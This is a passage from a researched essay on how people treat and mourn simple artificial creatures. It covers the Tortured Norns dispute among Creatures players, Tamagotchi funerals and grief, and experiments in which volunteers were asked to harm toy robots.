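The site eventually left GeoCities. In *Anti Norn?*, redhammer asked the newsgroup for a copy of the vanished site, and another player replied with an archived address from August 2000, torturednorns.homecreatures.com. AntiNorn also mentioned what visitors could hear on "the original site", which implies there was a later one. It is unknown whether GeoCities expelled him or he chose to move.

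The new address appears to be on HomeCreatures, a *Creatures* fan site started in 1999 that carried interviews with the game's developers. If so, somebody in the community was hosting Tortured Norns within about two years of the death threats. Fanlore reports that HomeCreatures was never archived, which may be true of its main pages but is hard to reconcile with the address that redhammer received.

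Some of AntiNorn's opponents formed a protest group called Equal Rights For Norns. The wiki's editors mention several pro-norn societies but don't describe what any of them did. Fanlore lists a Rights for Norns Society, which may have been another of these or Equal Rights For Norns under a different name. No membership figures survive for any of these groups.

On the newsgroup, the quarrel about one man's website turned into an argument about whether norns were alive. The media scholar Sarah Kember discussed the game in a chapter of her 2003 book, *Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life*, and Mackie reports that her analysis of newsgroup posts from the height of the dispute found the same link between torture and aliveness. This supports the wiki's account because Kember worked from what players wrote at the time. A smaller group of players set norns' rights aside and worried that torture sites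 would encourage real violence in young visitors. They accepted that AntiNorn could play as he liked, but pointed out that web filters might not block his pages because the subject was a game.

Players had already been asking what counted as cruelty for reasons unrelated to AntiNorn. In *Wolfling / Feral Runs*, published in November 1998, Voskuil (1998) answered common questions about leaving norns to fend for themselves, including "Isn't that cruel?" Voskuil replied that it depends on how you look at it, and that norns bred to look after themselves might be better off than norns that needed constant watching to eat.

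The same document warns that norns in these runs may starve, drown, or crowd together and hit one another. A player who left the game on overnight could easily kill more norns than AntiNorn did in an evening. Voskuil's advice on these runs was scheduled to be posted to the newsgroup every two weeks. A site called Feral Farms, which the wiki's editors mention alongside Tortured Norns as "somewhat less contentious", probably took its name from this practice.

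### Rehabilitation and "adoption"

Some players downloaded AntiNorn's norns, treated them and offered the recovered animals on their own sites. Frauenfelder, who reported this while it was happening, counted "several" people doing it. Grand remembered websites set up as "rehab centers and adoption agencies". Mackie describes numerous agencies, run by players who acted like child psychologists and tried to resocialize the norns under something like a child protection service. The accounts differ on how many rescues there were. Frauenfelder's "several" is the safest estimate, although more players may have joined in after he wrote.

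AntiNorn was happy about the rescues. He had wanted to give bored breeders something difficult to do, and the rescuers unintentionally gave him part of what he wanted, since a norn with a hidden poison, bad habits and a defective gene was a harder puzzle than a healthy one. They also improved the lives of their own copies of the norns, if a norn's life can go better or worse for the norn.

Mackie also claims that the change from "trading" norns to "adopting" them traces back to AntiNorn. On this account, players first spoke of adoption when they took in abused norns, and later used the word for every norn offered for download. The exchange of norns is older than the affair, since the developers built it into the first game, so the claim concerns only the word and the attitude that goes with it.

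The evidence for this claim is thin. Mackie cites no dated page on which the new usage appears. Frauenfelder describes players rehabilitating norns and offering them "for download", but never uses the word "adoption" in the article, although it would have suited the story. Grand does use the word, but he was writing after he left CyberLife in 1999, and by then he could have picked it up anywhere.

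The Creatures Wiki page on the Norn Adoption Center invites players to upload their creatures so that others can adopt them and "liven up the gene pool". The page is undated and does not mention abuse. It is consistent with Mackie's account, in which the meaning of "adoption" widened, but equally consistent with the word never having had anything to do with abuse.

People used the same language for other digital pets. A commenter on SplurgyA's history remembers that players of Dogz and Catz offered their pets for download or adoption on personal websites. At about 11 or 12, the commenter and a younger sister had such a page, and even an "anti abuse" site. This single memory from more than twenty years ago does not establish how common such sites were or what abuse the sisters had in mind. Still, it makes a simpler explanation likely, which is that players of several games independently borrowed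 the word "adoption" from real cats and dogs. AntiNorn may have made adoption more popular among *Creatures* players, and he probably gave it a more serious meaning, but Mackie has not shown that he started it.

### Steve Grand's reaction

Grand had expected something like this. In an early note on the concept of the norn, which the wiki's editors quote, he imagined a creature that would suit every kind of customer. A naturalist would want to study it, a father to teach it soccer, a granny to dress it up, "and a complete b***ard to butcher mercilessly". He had killing in mind more than prolonged torment, but the note shows that he had thought about cruel players and did not see them as a reason to change the design.

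He could also be flippant about his own part. He opens one article, in a passage also quoted on the Creatures Wiki, by describing how carefully he assembles tiny, defenseless virtual creatures, and ends the passage with "And then I kill them."

In his book *Creation*, he wrote that he was "so pleased" about Tortured Norns. He had wanted the game, if it influenced people at all, to make them ask what life is, and the site forced them to consider whether hurting a norn really was cruel. He kept quiet because he still represented the company that made *Creatures* and was afraid of upsetting its customers. AntiNorn told Frauenfelder that CyberLife had never contacted him.

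It was a sensible commercial decision, but it left players to argue without the person who knew most about how norns worked. A short message from their designer could have taught a good deal to an angry teenager who had read on the box that norns were alive. Grand had posted to the newsgroup before. In a 1997 message preserved in *are they alive*, he said he was writing because he would soon speak at a conference.

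The hostility surprised him. In the book he recalls that AntiNorn, the "poor guy", received an enormous amount of hate mail, much of which showed more regard for the creatures than for the life of a human being. The rehabilitation sites pleased him far more, because their owners were going out of their way to protect artificial beings instead of fearing them. He wrote that they may have been overreacting, but that he was "glad of the sentiment".

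Grand is a less reliable source on what happened among the players than on what CyberLife did and why he himself said nothing. He says the players excluded AntiNorn from the online community "for a long time", but snowcalico, who joined the newsgroup in 1998, later listed AntiNorn among its frequent posters with no sign of disapproval. Many players may have shunned him, but he could still post.

The company did not remove the slap from its main games. A commenter on SplurgyA's history believes that in the two simpler games for young children, players could spray norns with water but not hit them. Nobody has connected that change with AntiNorn, and the players' age would have been reason enough for it.

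### How the dispute faded

A few other torture sites opened but attracted less attention than the first. The pro-norn societies drowned out the players who were worried about real violence. Then, according to the wiki's editors, the whole debate dwindled as people lost interest in the games. Tortured Norns was still online in August 2000, at least two years after it opened.

The company that made the games had closed by the time snowcalico came back to the newsgroup in May 2004, and a regular warned that there was less activity "than there once was, back in its heyday". redhammer's request for the torture site probably dates from that October, based on what appears to be a timestamp in the message's header. redhammer had been looking for the site "for ages". Two people suggested where to find it, and nobody in the thread objected.

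## How and why did people mourn Tamagotchis and other digital pets?

Children in many countries cried over the Tamagotchi, a much simpler digital pet than a norn. It was a plastic egg on a key chain, with three buttons and a small black-and-white screen. Bandai, the toy company that made it, began selling it in Japan in November 1996 and sold more than 40 million in two years, according to the design magazine Domus (2026). When the creature on the screen died, some owners buried the toy or wrote an obituary. Others hatched a new creature the same day, and a few had wanted the old one to die.

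### Two meters and a beep

Akihiro Yokoi, who ran a small toy-invention firm in Tokyo, created the Tamagotchi with Aki Maita of Bandai. In a 1997 interview quoted in Disegno's *Preteen Dreams*, he said that pets are cute only 20 to 30 percent of the time and a lot of trouble otherwise. But he thought that "you also start to love them when you take care of them", so he made the work of caring for a pet central to the toy.

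To start a Tamagotchi, the owner pulled out a paper tab and set the clock, and about five minutes later an egg on the screen hatched. The official Tamagotchi setup guide lists one button to select, one to confirm and one to cancel. *How Tamagotchi Trained Millennials for the Era of Needy Devices* (Monteiro, 2025) quotes the original instructions, which describe a hunger meter and a happiness meter. Each had four hearts, all empty at the start, and the owner filled them by feeding the creature and playing with it.

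The owner also had to clean up droppings, give medicine (sometimes two or three injections) and discipline the creature when it beeped without needing anything. It usually slept at night and beeped once or twice an hour during the day, at irregular intervals. The creature grew up cute if it was well kept, but became what the instructions called "an unattractive alien" if it was neglected.

A Tamagotchi died if its owner left it alone for more than five or six hours during the day, according to *Tamagotchi* (Lawson, 1997), a New York Times article published three weeks after the toy reached American shops. But Machiko Kusahara, a media scholar whom Monteiro quotes, remembered that a day without food or a few hours without cleaning made the creature seriously ill, and that it could die if its owner then gave it no medicine.

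Good care could delay a Tamagotchi's death but not prevent it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Keeping Tamagotchi Alive* (2021) gives the average life of a well-kept Tamagotchi as about 12 days, while a Bandai executive told Lawson that careful owners could expect about 30 days.

When a Tamagotchi died in Japan, the screen showed a ghost beside a gravestone. Bandai softened this in the American version, where the creature grew wings and, according to the packaging, returned to its home planet. The company maintained that the American creatures did not die. In both countries, owners could reset the toy and hatch a new egg, but they could not bring the old creature back.

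A Tamagotchi's internal state was very simple. Its two meters each showed from zero to four hearts, which allowed only 25 combinations. If sickness, droppings, sleep and misbehavior are each counted as a yes-or-no condition, the total rises to 400. The toy must also have stored the creature's age and something about its past care, since these affected how it grew up. Nothing in the instructions suggests that a Tamagotchi could learn, as a norn could.

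Earlier Japanese games about raising a creature ran on home computers and looked more realistic. Kusahara thought the Tamagotchi differed by giving up realistic appearance and behavior and focusing on psychological impact. Monteiro adds that its unpredictable beeps made the creature seem alive.

### From care to attachment

Academics have supported Yokoi's idea that care produces love. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that people are psychologically programmed "to love what we nurture". The psychologist Alison Gopnik, whom Monteiro quotes, makes the same claim about relationships between people, saying that we love others because we care for them, not the other way round.

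Turkle also interviewed children, asking them whether the Furby, a furry talking toy from 1998, was alive (Turkle, 2004). Children in her studies around 1980 had judged whether computers were alive by whether they knew things or had intentions. Those asked about the Furby instead described how they felt about it and how they thought it felt about them. Katherine, five, said that it was "more alive than a Tamagotchi because it sleeps with me". Jen, nine, liked taking care of her Furby and guessed that it was alive, but only as alive as something can be if it doesn't eat.

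These interviews are good evidence of how some children reasoned, but Turkle does not say how many gave each kind of answer. The interviews she prints are about Furbies and mention the Tamagotchi only for comparison.

Care did not always lead to affection. Ilyssa Meren, a nine-year-old in Manhattan, found her Tamagotchi easy to look after until it began beeping constantly and woke her at four in the morning. "I want it to die," she told Lawson. "It's driving me crazy." She had done the same chores as the children who grieved, so chores alone cannot explain their grief.

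Part of the difference may come from what the owner thought the pet was. Judith Donath, a researcher on online social life quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *As artificial intelligence evolves, digital pets are making a comeback* (2019), said that time spent on an artificial pet is self-indulgent if we think of it as a game, but responsible and altruistic if we think of it as an animal.

Masters of Media's *‘She was loved, and she loved back’* (2011) describes a mother and daughter who disagreed in this way. When the daughter sat in the back of the car crying hysterically over her Tamagotchi, her mother told her that it was only a game and that she could press the reset button. As an adult, the daughter still thought she had loved it about as much as she would have loved a rabbit or a dog.

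Owners also felt guilty, because a dead Tamagotchi had often gone hungry while they slept or sat in class, unlike a hamster that dies of old age through no fault of its owner. In The Dartmouth's *Cyberpet torture* (1997), a college columnist called the toy "a digital guilt trip". The columnist found it about as interesting as a screensaver but would still have felt awful if it had died.

### Coffins in Cornwall

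The best-known Tamagotchi funeral took place at a pet cemetery in Pontsmill, Cornwall, England, where the owner, Terry Squires, had set aside a section for electronic pets. Danielle Perren, 14, buried hers there in a tiny wooden coffin. Burials and Beyond (2021), a blog about the history of death, quotes her as saying that she had felt very close to it and did not want to reset it because what came next would be "like a different thing". She knew this sounded stupid, but people bury their pets, and she thought they could bury other things they loved as well.

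Squires said owners in Switzerland, Germany, France, Canada and the United States had also sent him Tamagotchis to bury. According to VICE's *Why We Were Addicted to Our Tamagotchis*, the coffins were buried about six inches deep under small placards with names such as Zena, Maryan, Sid and Arty. Tech Monitor, citing the Sunday Telegraph, adds that the cemetery entered each name in a book of remembrance.

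Perren and another girl probably buried Sid and Arty on January 17, 1998, not 1997. Burials and Beyond gives the 1997 date and says the section opened in 1996, but the first European Tamagotchis went on sale in London on April 8, 1997, according to DW's *Digital pet Tamagotchi turns 25* (2022), and American shops had none until May. Squires could hardly have received dead ones from half a dozen countries by January 1997. VICE dates the section to 1998, and January 17 of that year was a Saturday, a likely day for two schoolgirls to hold a funeral.

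Three days later, about 20 people buried their virtual pets in the Hungarian town of Dunaszekcső. Most were schoolchildren, but The Independent's *News of the weird* (1998) also reported three professional mourners and a man dressed as Santa Claus. Whoever hired the professional mourners was putting on a show, though the children may have felt real grief. Squires had a business to promote, and a Reuters film crew recorded the Cornish burials, so publicity probably played a part there too.

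Perren's own behavior is harder to dismiss, because she buried a working toy when she could have had a new creature in minutes. Burials and Beyond says its writer, whose mother could not afford a real Tamagotchi, thought this terribly wasteful.

Many more owners put up online memorials that recorded a pet's name, age and cause of death. The owner of Joe the Dinosaur, "the first born", listed the cause as "Accidental Resetting" and said it happened in a jeans pocket. Banjo's owner blamed an enormous bowel movement. On the fan site TamaTalk, someone wrote of Akbar that "he was a part of me just as I was a part of him", and hoped he would fly with the birds in Tama heaven.

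Some of these are plainly jokes. Others read as sincere, and with Joe it is hard to tell. A solemn tone is weak evidence of sincerity, because the owners were using a form that already existed for real pets. LavaMind's *Virtual Pet Cemetery*, a memorial website, has an epitaph for Zoey, a miniature poodle run over in August 1995, more than a year before the first Tamagotchi was released. *Creatures* gave players a tombstone to fill in after every death, but Tamagotchi owners had to find somewhere to write their epitaphs.

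### Babysitters

Tamagotchis needed attention during school hours, so adults had to decide what to do with them. Carl Persis, the principal of an elementary school in Ormond Beach, Florida, banned the toys in the spring of 1997, according to Education Week's *Take Note* (1997). A school in Edgemont, New York, also banned them after third graders put down their pencils during a standardized test to feed their pets. In Newtown, Connecticut, *School Days May Spell Disaster For Local Gigapets* (Hogan, 1997) passed on the advice to let Grandma babysit.

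Mothers did much of the work of looking after Tamagotchis. Christine Glickman's nine-year-old son, Keith, gave her an hour's lesson before leaving his with her. Two days later it sprouted wings, which meant it had died. Evamy's *Friends you can count on* described children in Britain phoning home from school to ask whether their mothers had fed the pet.

According to DW, German teachers collected pupils' Tamagotchis in the morning and often handed back dead ones. Some adults charged to look after several at once. Other teachers used the craze in religious studies classes, asking pupils how friendship, love, death and grief could apply to life with a Tamagotchi.

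Bandai promised Americans a version with a pause button for the fall of 1997. Some owners had already found their own solutions, such as taking out the batteries or using pencil graphite to trigger a debugging signal that extended the pet's life.

### Was it bereavement?

Psychologists began warning about Tamagotchis almost as soon as the toy reached America. Lawson reported that Keith Glickman, nine, "cried hysterically and went crazy" when his Tamagotchi died, and that Mia Gliedman, also nine, was "extremely sad and depressed". Andrew Cohen, a psychologist at the Dalton School in Manhattan, told Lawson that the toy caused real loss and mourning. Children like to look after pets because it makes them feel important, he said, "but here the consequences are too high". Sylvia Rimm, a psychologist who wrote about parenting, thought the most caring children would suffer most.

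Keith was a pupil at Dalton, so Lawson's most dramatic case and her most worried expert, Cohen, came from the same school. Cohen may well have seen other upset children there, but he spoke three weeks after the launch, too early to know whether the distress would last.

In *A new pet rock for the digital generation*, a magazine article from the time of the craze, Karen Shanor, a psychologist in Washington, D.C., objected to "the dying and resetting" because real death is final. Cohen, by contrast, feared that the loss felt too real to children. Both could be right about different children, but together their warnings leave it unclear whether a parent should point out the reset button.

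In Britain, the psychologist Mark Griffiths wrote a two-page article, *Are virtual pets more demanding than the real thing* (Griffiths, 1997), whose subtitle refers to "bereavement" counselling (the quotation marks are his). When Evamy interviewed him for Design Week that year, Griffiths said there had been reports of children going through a bereavement process, and that this "has its good points". He compared the toy to a flight simulator, since practice with simulated loss might help with real loss, and he thought that the earlier people learned to cope with bereavement, the better.

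Griffiths offered no evidence that grieving for a Tamagotchi prepares a child for the death of a real pet. The nearest research concerns empathy, not grief. *Purr-ogrammed love* (Dodd, Fowler and Lottridge, 2025), a review of 45 academic texts on virtual pets, reports the results of Tsai's doctoral thesis, which tested a virtual dog on children. Empathy improved only in children who had never spent time with real pets. A simulated animal may therefore teach some empathy to children who can't learn it from a real one, but this doesn't show whether losing a Tamagotchi helps a child cope when the family dog dies.

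Carly Kocurek, a historian of video games, gave Cohen a simpler reply in Smithsonian Magazine. She saw no reason why play should exclude grief or loss, since children already feel a huge range of emotions. But Cohen's complaint was partly about degree. Someone could accept Kocurek's point and still think that a toy that can die during a math lesson is too demanding for a nine-year-old.

### How common was the grief?

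Nobody knows how many owners mourned their digital pets. Dodd and colleagues searched nine databases and report no figure. Twelve of their 45 texts discuss birth and death, and seven of those discuss only death, but much of this writing is about what the toy means rather than how many people cried.

Newspapers were looking for upset children, but they also found some who didn't grieve. Of the four young owners in Lawson's article, Keith and Mia grieved, Ilyssa wanted her pet dead, and Courtney Glickman, 13, did not seem at all sad. Courtney was apparently the older sister of Keith, who had been hysterical, so reactions to the toy differed even within one family.

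When people grieved for digital pets, their grief was often short. Greenman, a parent in *A new pet rock for the digital generation*, described "a lot of stress and agitation around the house" after two Tamagotchis died, which ended when the children reset them. In Burials and Beyond, the writer cried one morning over Compu Kitty, a cheaper rival to the Tamagotchi, and stopped after the reset. It died again six hours later, and from then on the circle of life seemed more like "a predictable cycle of button pushing and bleeps".

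Some people remember the distress decades later. Dani Bunda, a collector who was 27 when she spoke to Smithsonian Magazine, could still picture the kitchen where her sister discovered that her Tamagotchi had died. But such memories don't mean that people mourned for years, and those who still collect Tamagotchis or write essays about them probably cared more than most.

Boredom must have ended more owners' attachment to their Tamagotchis than death did. Annie O'Rourke, a philosopher whose 1998 article Dodd and colleagues discuss, pointed out that once a user is bored with the pet, its death "is not even noticed". If so, an owner grieves only when a Tamagotchi dies in the few days or weeks while it is still interesting. Most of the 40 million sold in the first two years were probably put away and forgotten.

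Researchers who spent time with players describe the mourning more fully than newspapers did, but they don't count how many people mourned. The anthropologist Anne Allison studied Japanese toys and their fans in Japan and the United States for her 2006 book *Millennial Monsters*. Dodd and colleagues cite her account of one user's anguish over a dead pet. Allison attributed the attachment partly to the toy's portability, since owners took it everywhere. She also told VICE about a Japanese mother who said, sincerely, that her son was a loner and thank God he had a Tamagotchi.

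In 1999, the media scholars Bloch and Lemish published *Disposable Love*, one of the earliest academic studies of the Tamagotchi. According to Dodd and colleagues, Bloch and Lemish credited the toy with teaching care but worried that it made death seem less serious. They also noted that it suddenly vanished from shops after its huge success, which doesn't fit well with the idea that millions of children had formed deep attachments to it.

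What children say about these toys doesn't always match what they do with them. In preschool fieldwork that Dodd and colleagues describe, children told their teachers that they enjoyed the caregiving and the responsibility, but spent their time playing the mini-games built into later models. Children know what adults like to hear, so a reporter or sociologist who asks a child about caring for a pet may hear about more affection than an observer would see.

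Given a choice, children also tended to favor something soft. In a 2015 experiment by Aguiar, included in the same review, children aged four to six decided whether phrases, such as one about a friend who always wants to play, fitted a toy pug, a pug in the video game *Nintendogs*, or both. They tended to choose the toy, especially for phrases about love. Katherine had similarly ranked her Furby above a Tamagotchi.

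Dodd and colleagues repeat the claim that the Tamagotchi directly caused nervous breakdowns and deaths. They cite only two theoretical works, by Slavoj Žižek and by Wrye, and give no names, dates or medical reports, so the claim is best treated as a rumor.

### Killing them on purpose

Some owners accepted that their pets would die. In Tes' *Dead as the Tamagotchi* (1997), a boy called Robert has kept a virtual dinosaur alive for a couple of weeks, with many concerned phone calls about its health. When he learns that he cannot take it to school and that the writer will not look after it, he hesitates, brightens and says, "It'll just have to die then." Ilyssa Meren similarly planned neither to kill her Tamagotchi nor to reset it.

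Others killed pets that belonged to someone else. Tes reported that older siblings "took malicious pleasure" in overfeeding or over-disciplining a little brother's pets. Dodd and colleagues report that the Slovenian philosopher Žižek thought the toy bred "virtual murderers among children", the cyberspace counterpart of a child torturing a cat or a butterfly to death, and he asked whether the Tamagotchi was today's Satan.

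His wider argument is about what he calls interpassivity, in which an object takes part in life on a person's behalf. His example is canned laughter, where the television laughs at the joke so that the viewer does not have to. He considered the Tamagotchi the ultimate interpassive device because it continually orders its owner to feed it, clean it and entertain it. The comparison is not obvious, because a Tamagotchi creates work for its owner instead of saving effort as canned laughter does. He is probably right that an owner who obeys a beep has not chosen to be kind, but Tes noted that children also discussed their pets' diets and manners at length, which nothing on the screen required them to do.

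Another problem with the comparison to torturing a cat is that a brother who overfeeds his sister's Tamagotchi wants to upset his sister. Žižek himself observed that this bullying works because the bully knows the owner is attached to the pet. The cruelty therefore has a human victim, whatever one thinks about the pet. AntiNorn, by contrast, mostly tortured his own norns, and the players who threatened him were angry on the norns' behalf.

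Tes took the opposite view from Žižek and dismissed the worry about virtual pets as moral panic. Its writer saw them as dolls that children use to act out gratitude and anger about their own upbringing. Children have always thrown dolls into corners, and although a child who did that to an animal would be disturbed, it was "okay to total your Tamagotchi". On this view, the reset is useful because it lets a child behave badly and then try again.

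### What a reset could not replace

The Greenman children and Danielle Perren could all reset their digital pets, but only the Greenmans wanted to. A reset brought back the egg, the hatching, the beeps and the chores, which was enough for a child who missed having something to look after.

Perren said that the next one would be "a different thing", as though she had lost an individual, but it is hard to say what made her Tamagotchi one. A norn's file held its own genes and everything it had learned, so a new egg could not replace it. Every Tamagotchi of the same model ran the same program, and a reset returned it to the same starting point. Natalie Silvanovich, a security engineer who extracted the code from some later models, found that an owner could control many of the outcomes and that others were purely random. A second creature might therefore grow up differently from the first or turn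 out just like it. If they turned out alike, only the first one's history would set it apart, and most of that history existed in Perren's memory.

Akbar's owner mourned a relationship. The memorial describes a friend and brother who was always there in dark times and who understood his owner. A Tamagotchi could be there because it hung on a key chain, but it could not understand anyone. Dodd and colleagues conclude that love for a virtual pet is one-sided and that its benefits come entirely from how the user interprets the exchange. Still, the owner's side of the relationship was real, and it included habits, worries and a companion to think about during the day, which all stopped when the creature died.

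For other owners, losing a pet was more like losing a saved game. The Dartmouth's columnist wanted to keep going mainly because of the time already spent, and Joe the Dinosaur's "good life" disappeared when something in a pocket pressed a switch. People are annoyed when they lose hours of progress in any game, but they rarely hold a funeral for it. A lost record of care can explain the columnist's reluctance to stop, but not why an owner would put a pet in a coffin.

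Toy makers could have avoided this mourning by making pets that never die, and some buyers preferred that. Turkle quotes a woman who thought AIBO, Sony's robot dog, was better than a real one, partly because it "won't die suddenly and make you feel very sad". But Burials and Beyond suggests that people may have loved the Tamagotchi more than other digital pets because it was bound to die. Bandai kept death in the toy but continued to soften it. In an American model from 2014, the creature packs its bags and leaves.

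## How do people react in experiments when a simple machine is harmed?

There are no known controlled experiments on cruelty to norns. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other simple things, mostly small robots. Researchers have shown volunteers films of someone tormenting a toy dinosaur, told them to smash crawling robots with hammers, and asked them which artificial beings it would be worse to harm.

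These studies measure distress, hesitation or moral judgment, which don't always go together. Distress is the bad feeling a person has when a machine is harmed, and researchers detect it with questionnaires or bodily signs of arousal. Hesitation is a delay or refusal when researchers ask a person to harm the machine. Moral judgment is a person's opinion about whether the harm is wrong. Someone could feel distressed by a film of a man kicking a robot, later kick one without hesitating, and think neither act was wrong.

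### Moving shapes

People see motives in things much simpler than robots. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened, and only one described it in geometric terms. The rest wrote about living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and escaped. Heider and Simmel asked another group to treat the shapes as people and describe their characters, and nearly everyone called the large triangle aggressive or something similar.

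*To kill a mockingbird robot* (Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues, 2007) cites an experiment by Tremoulet and Feldman in which a single object on a screen seemed alive purely because of how it moved. According to other research the paper cites, the impression is stronger when a shape avoids obstacles or appears to seek a goal. Norns do both, so it is not surprising that their own developers saw "unrequited love" in a chase.

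Heider and Simmel's experiment shows how easily people describe moving things as if they had minds, but not whether people care what happens to those things. Heider and Simmel did not measure distress, hesitation or moral judgment. Their students could call a triangle a bully without believing that it had hurt anyone, and asking people to write down what happened in a film encourages them to tell a story.

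### A dinosaur on film

Pleo is a toy robot shaped like a baby dinosaur, made by Ugobe. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2013), Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues showed people one film of a person treating a Pleo kindly and another of a person torturing it. Forty people took part, according to a press release, *Humans feel empathy for robots*. The robot purred and babbled in the friendly film and cried and made choking noises in the other, according to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*.

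The viewers showed more physiological arousal during the torture film. Afterwards they reported more negative feelings and fewer positive ones, and they expressed concern for the robot. The arousal makes their reports of distress more convincing, because people who guess what a researcher hopes to hear can adjust their answers more easily than their arousal.

The cause of their distress is less clear. The torture film had unpleasant noises and showed a person behaving brutally, and either might upset a viewer who did not care about the robot. The participants also only watched, so the experiment does not show whether they would have refused to hurt the Pleo themselves.

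Participants who had played with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand reacted no differently from those who had never seen one. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people love what they look after, because ten minutes is very little time to become attached. Tamagotchi owners had days of feeding and cleaning, and norn owners had hours.

The same research group then put 14 people in a brain scanner and showed them affectionate and violent treatment of a person, a robot and an inanimate object (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues, 2013, *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots*). The object, which Scientific American describes as a green box, let the researchers compare violence against the robot with violence against something nobody would mistake for an animal.

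According to the paper's abstract, violence against the robot and violence against the person produced similar activity in limbic structures, which are parts of the brain involved in emotion. The press release instead reports this similarity for affectionate treatment. In both accounts, viewers seemed to feel more concern for the person than for the robot when the treatment was violent.

That difference is probably the safer finding. Limbic structures are active in many emotional states, so similar activity does not prove that people felt the same thing for the robot as for the person. The sample of fourteen people was also very small, and watching staged violence while lying in a scanner is an unusual setting for an emotional response to a toy.

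### Hammers

Bartneck and colleagues, at Eindhoven University of Technology, wanted to know whether people are more reluctant to destroy a robot that behaves intelligently. They used the Crawling Microbug, a small, cheap robot with two light sensors. The robot followed a flashlight when both sensors were at full sensitivity and wandered at random when one was at its minimum.

Twenty-five students each played with one of these robots for three minutes. The experimenter had told them the study was about evolving intelligent robots and that a computer was assessing how this one behaved. The computer always reported that the robot had not evolved far enough. The experimenter then handed the student a hammer and said that they must kill the robot at once, before it could pass its genes to the next generation. If a student hesitated, the experimenter repeated the order, and stopped only after three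 refusals in a row.

Students hit the wandering robot 9.6 times on average and the one that followed the light 3.4 times. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the robot's intelligence had affected how people destroyed it, but they were cautious about interpreting the number of hits. Students had to keep hitting until the robot stopped moving and its lights went out, so one person who pitied it might have killed it with a single hard blow, to spare it, while another might have tapped it many times. Bartneck and colleagues saw both patterns on their videos. A robot that wanders at random may also just be harder to hit.

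The researchers had planned to time how long each student hesitated, which would have been much easier to interpret, but they could not because the camera recorded no sound. They called it "embarrassing that our study had been compromised by such a simple problem".

The damage to the robots did not clearly depend on how intelligent they were. Men broke theirs into 6.9 pieces on average and women into 4.1, but in the videos the women simply seemed to have more trouble with the hammer. Dividing the students by gender as well as by robot left only five to nine people in each group. The researchers could not test more students because all the robots had been broken.

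Many of the students seemed to feel bad about killing the robot. One said, "The robot is innocent," and another said, "This is inhumane!" Almost all of them giggled or laughed while they did it. Bartneck and colleagues compare this to the nervous laughter in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter pressed ordinary people to give what they thought were painful electric shocks to a stranger. Some may also have laughed because they found it funny to hit a toy with a hammer.

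The students at least scratched all 25 robots, and 17 of the robots lost at least one piece. This is weak evidence that the students were indifferent, because an experimenter stood there insisting that the robot had to die. Many of Milgram's participants also obeyed an experimenter while plainly distressed.

In an earlier experiment, described by Bartneck and Hu in *Exploring the abuse of robots* (2008), Bartneck adapted Milgram's procedure so that participants had to give electric shocks to a robot. They showed fewer concerns than people show about shocking another person. Both experiments put people under pressure to obey, so they are more useful for comparing how people treat different victims than for showing what anyone would do to a robot unprompted.

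People may also be reluctant to smash a robot because robots cost money. A student might have gone easier on the Microbug that followed the light because it looked more expensive. Bartneck and colleagues replied that this explanation assumes people see the robot as lifeless, since someone told to kill a horse would worry about taking a life before worrying about the price. But they were trying to find out whether people saw the Microbug as alive, and they had not included a separate measure of that.

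In a follow-up experiment, researchers asked people to switch a robot off instead of smashing it. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) report in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* that people hesitated longer when the robot had behaved intelligently, particularly if it had also been agreeable. Switching a robot off does no visible damage, so fear of breaking something expensive is a less likely explanation for the hesitation.

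### Hitting Frank

Kate Darling, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first ran an informal test in which she asked people to name some robots, play with them, and then torture and kill them. Most people hesitated, according to YES! Magazine's *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (2015), but without a comparison group Darling could not say why. The naming, the play, or just the surprise of the request might have mattered.

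She and her colleagues then designed a controlled experiment with the Hexbug Nano, a toy that looks and moves like a small insect. They recruited 101 people through university mailing lists. Each person watched a Hexbug either scuttle around on a table or lie still. The experimenter then placed the toy on a board with a hidden magnet that held it in place, took out a mallet and asked the person to hit the toy.

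Some participants first read a short story about the toy. In one version, the toy was called Frank, a friendly bug who liked to play and whose favorite color was red. In the other, it had a history but no name or personality. "This object" had been around the lab for a few months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. A third group read no story.

Darling and colleagues measured how long people waited to strike after the instruction ended. They assigned anyone who refused a time one second longer than the longest measured delay. On average, people who had read about Frank waited 5.4 seconds, compared with 6.1 seconds for those who had read the other story and 3.5 seconds for those given no story.

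The difference was clearest when the toy had been lying still. People waited 6.5 seconds if they had read either story and 2.6 seconds if they had not. For moving toys, the times were 5.1 and 4.4 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. Movement alone made no significant difference, which is surprising given Heider and Simmel's work. Darling and colleagues suggest that some people dislike insects and were happy to hit a toy that scuttled like one. They also wondered whether the toy's simple movements disappointed people who had just read about a playful character.

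To check whether empathy explained the pauses, the researchers gave everyone a standard questionnaire after the experiment. People who scored high on empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others, paused for 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 seconds for people who scored low. If people had paused only because they worried about the price of the toy, the length of the pause should not have depended on how compassionate they were.

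This is a better answer to the objection about property than Bartneck had, but it does not settle the matter, because compassionate people may also take more care with other people's belongings. Among those who saw a still toy, however, empathic concern correlated with longer pauses only if they had read a story (0.37, compared with −0.12 without one). General carefulness would not explain that difference, unless the stories made it seem that the lab had kept the toy for months and would miss it.

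The story comparisons also have weaknesses. The overall differences between each story and no story were barely statistically significant, in tests for longer pauses only. Each of the six combinations of story and movement had just 16 to 18 people. Someone who reads that Frank is really friendly and is then given a mallet could also guess that the researchers are interested in whether they will hesitate. People filled in the questionnaire last, so those who had just hesitated may have rated themselves as more compassionate, although Darling and colleagues assumed that the questionnaire measured a stable trait.

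The experiment measured how long participants hesitated before hitting a toy robot, and they paused for only a few seconds. One participant, after reading the toy's profile, explained the pause by writing "I had sympathy with him", because both of them had been in the lab for a few months. Others may have paused because it is strange to be told to hit something during a study of robots, so the hesitation does not show that anyone thought hitting the toy was wrong.

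### Cries

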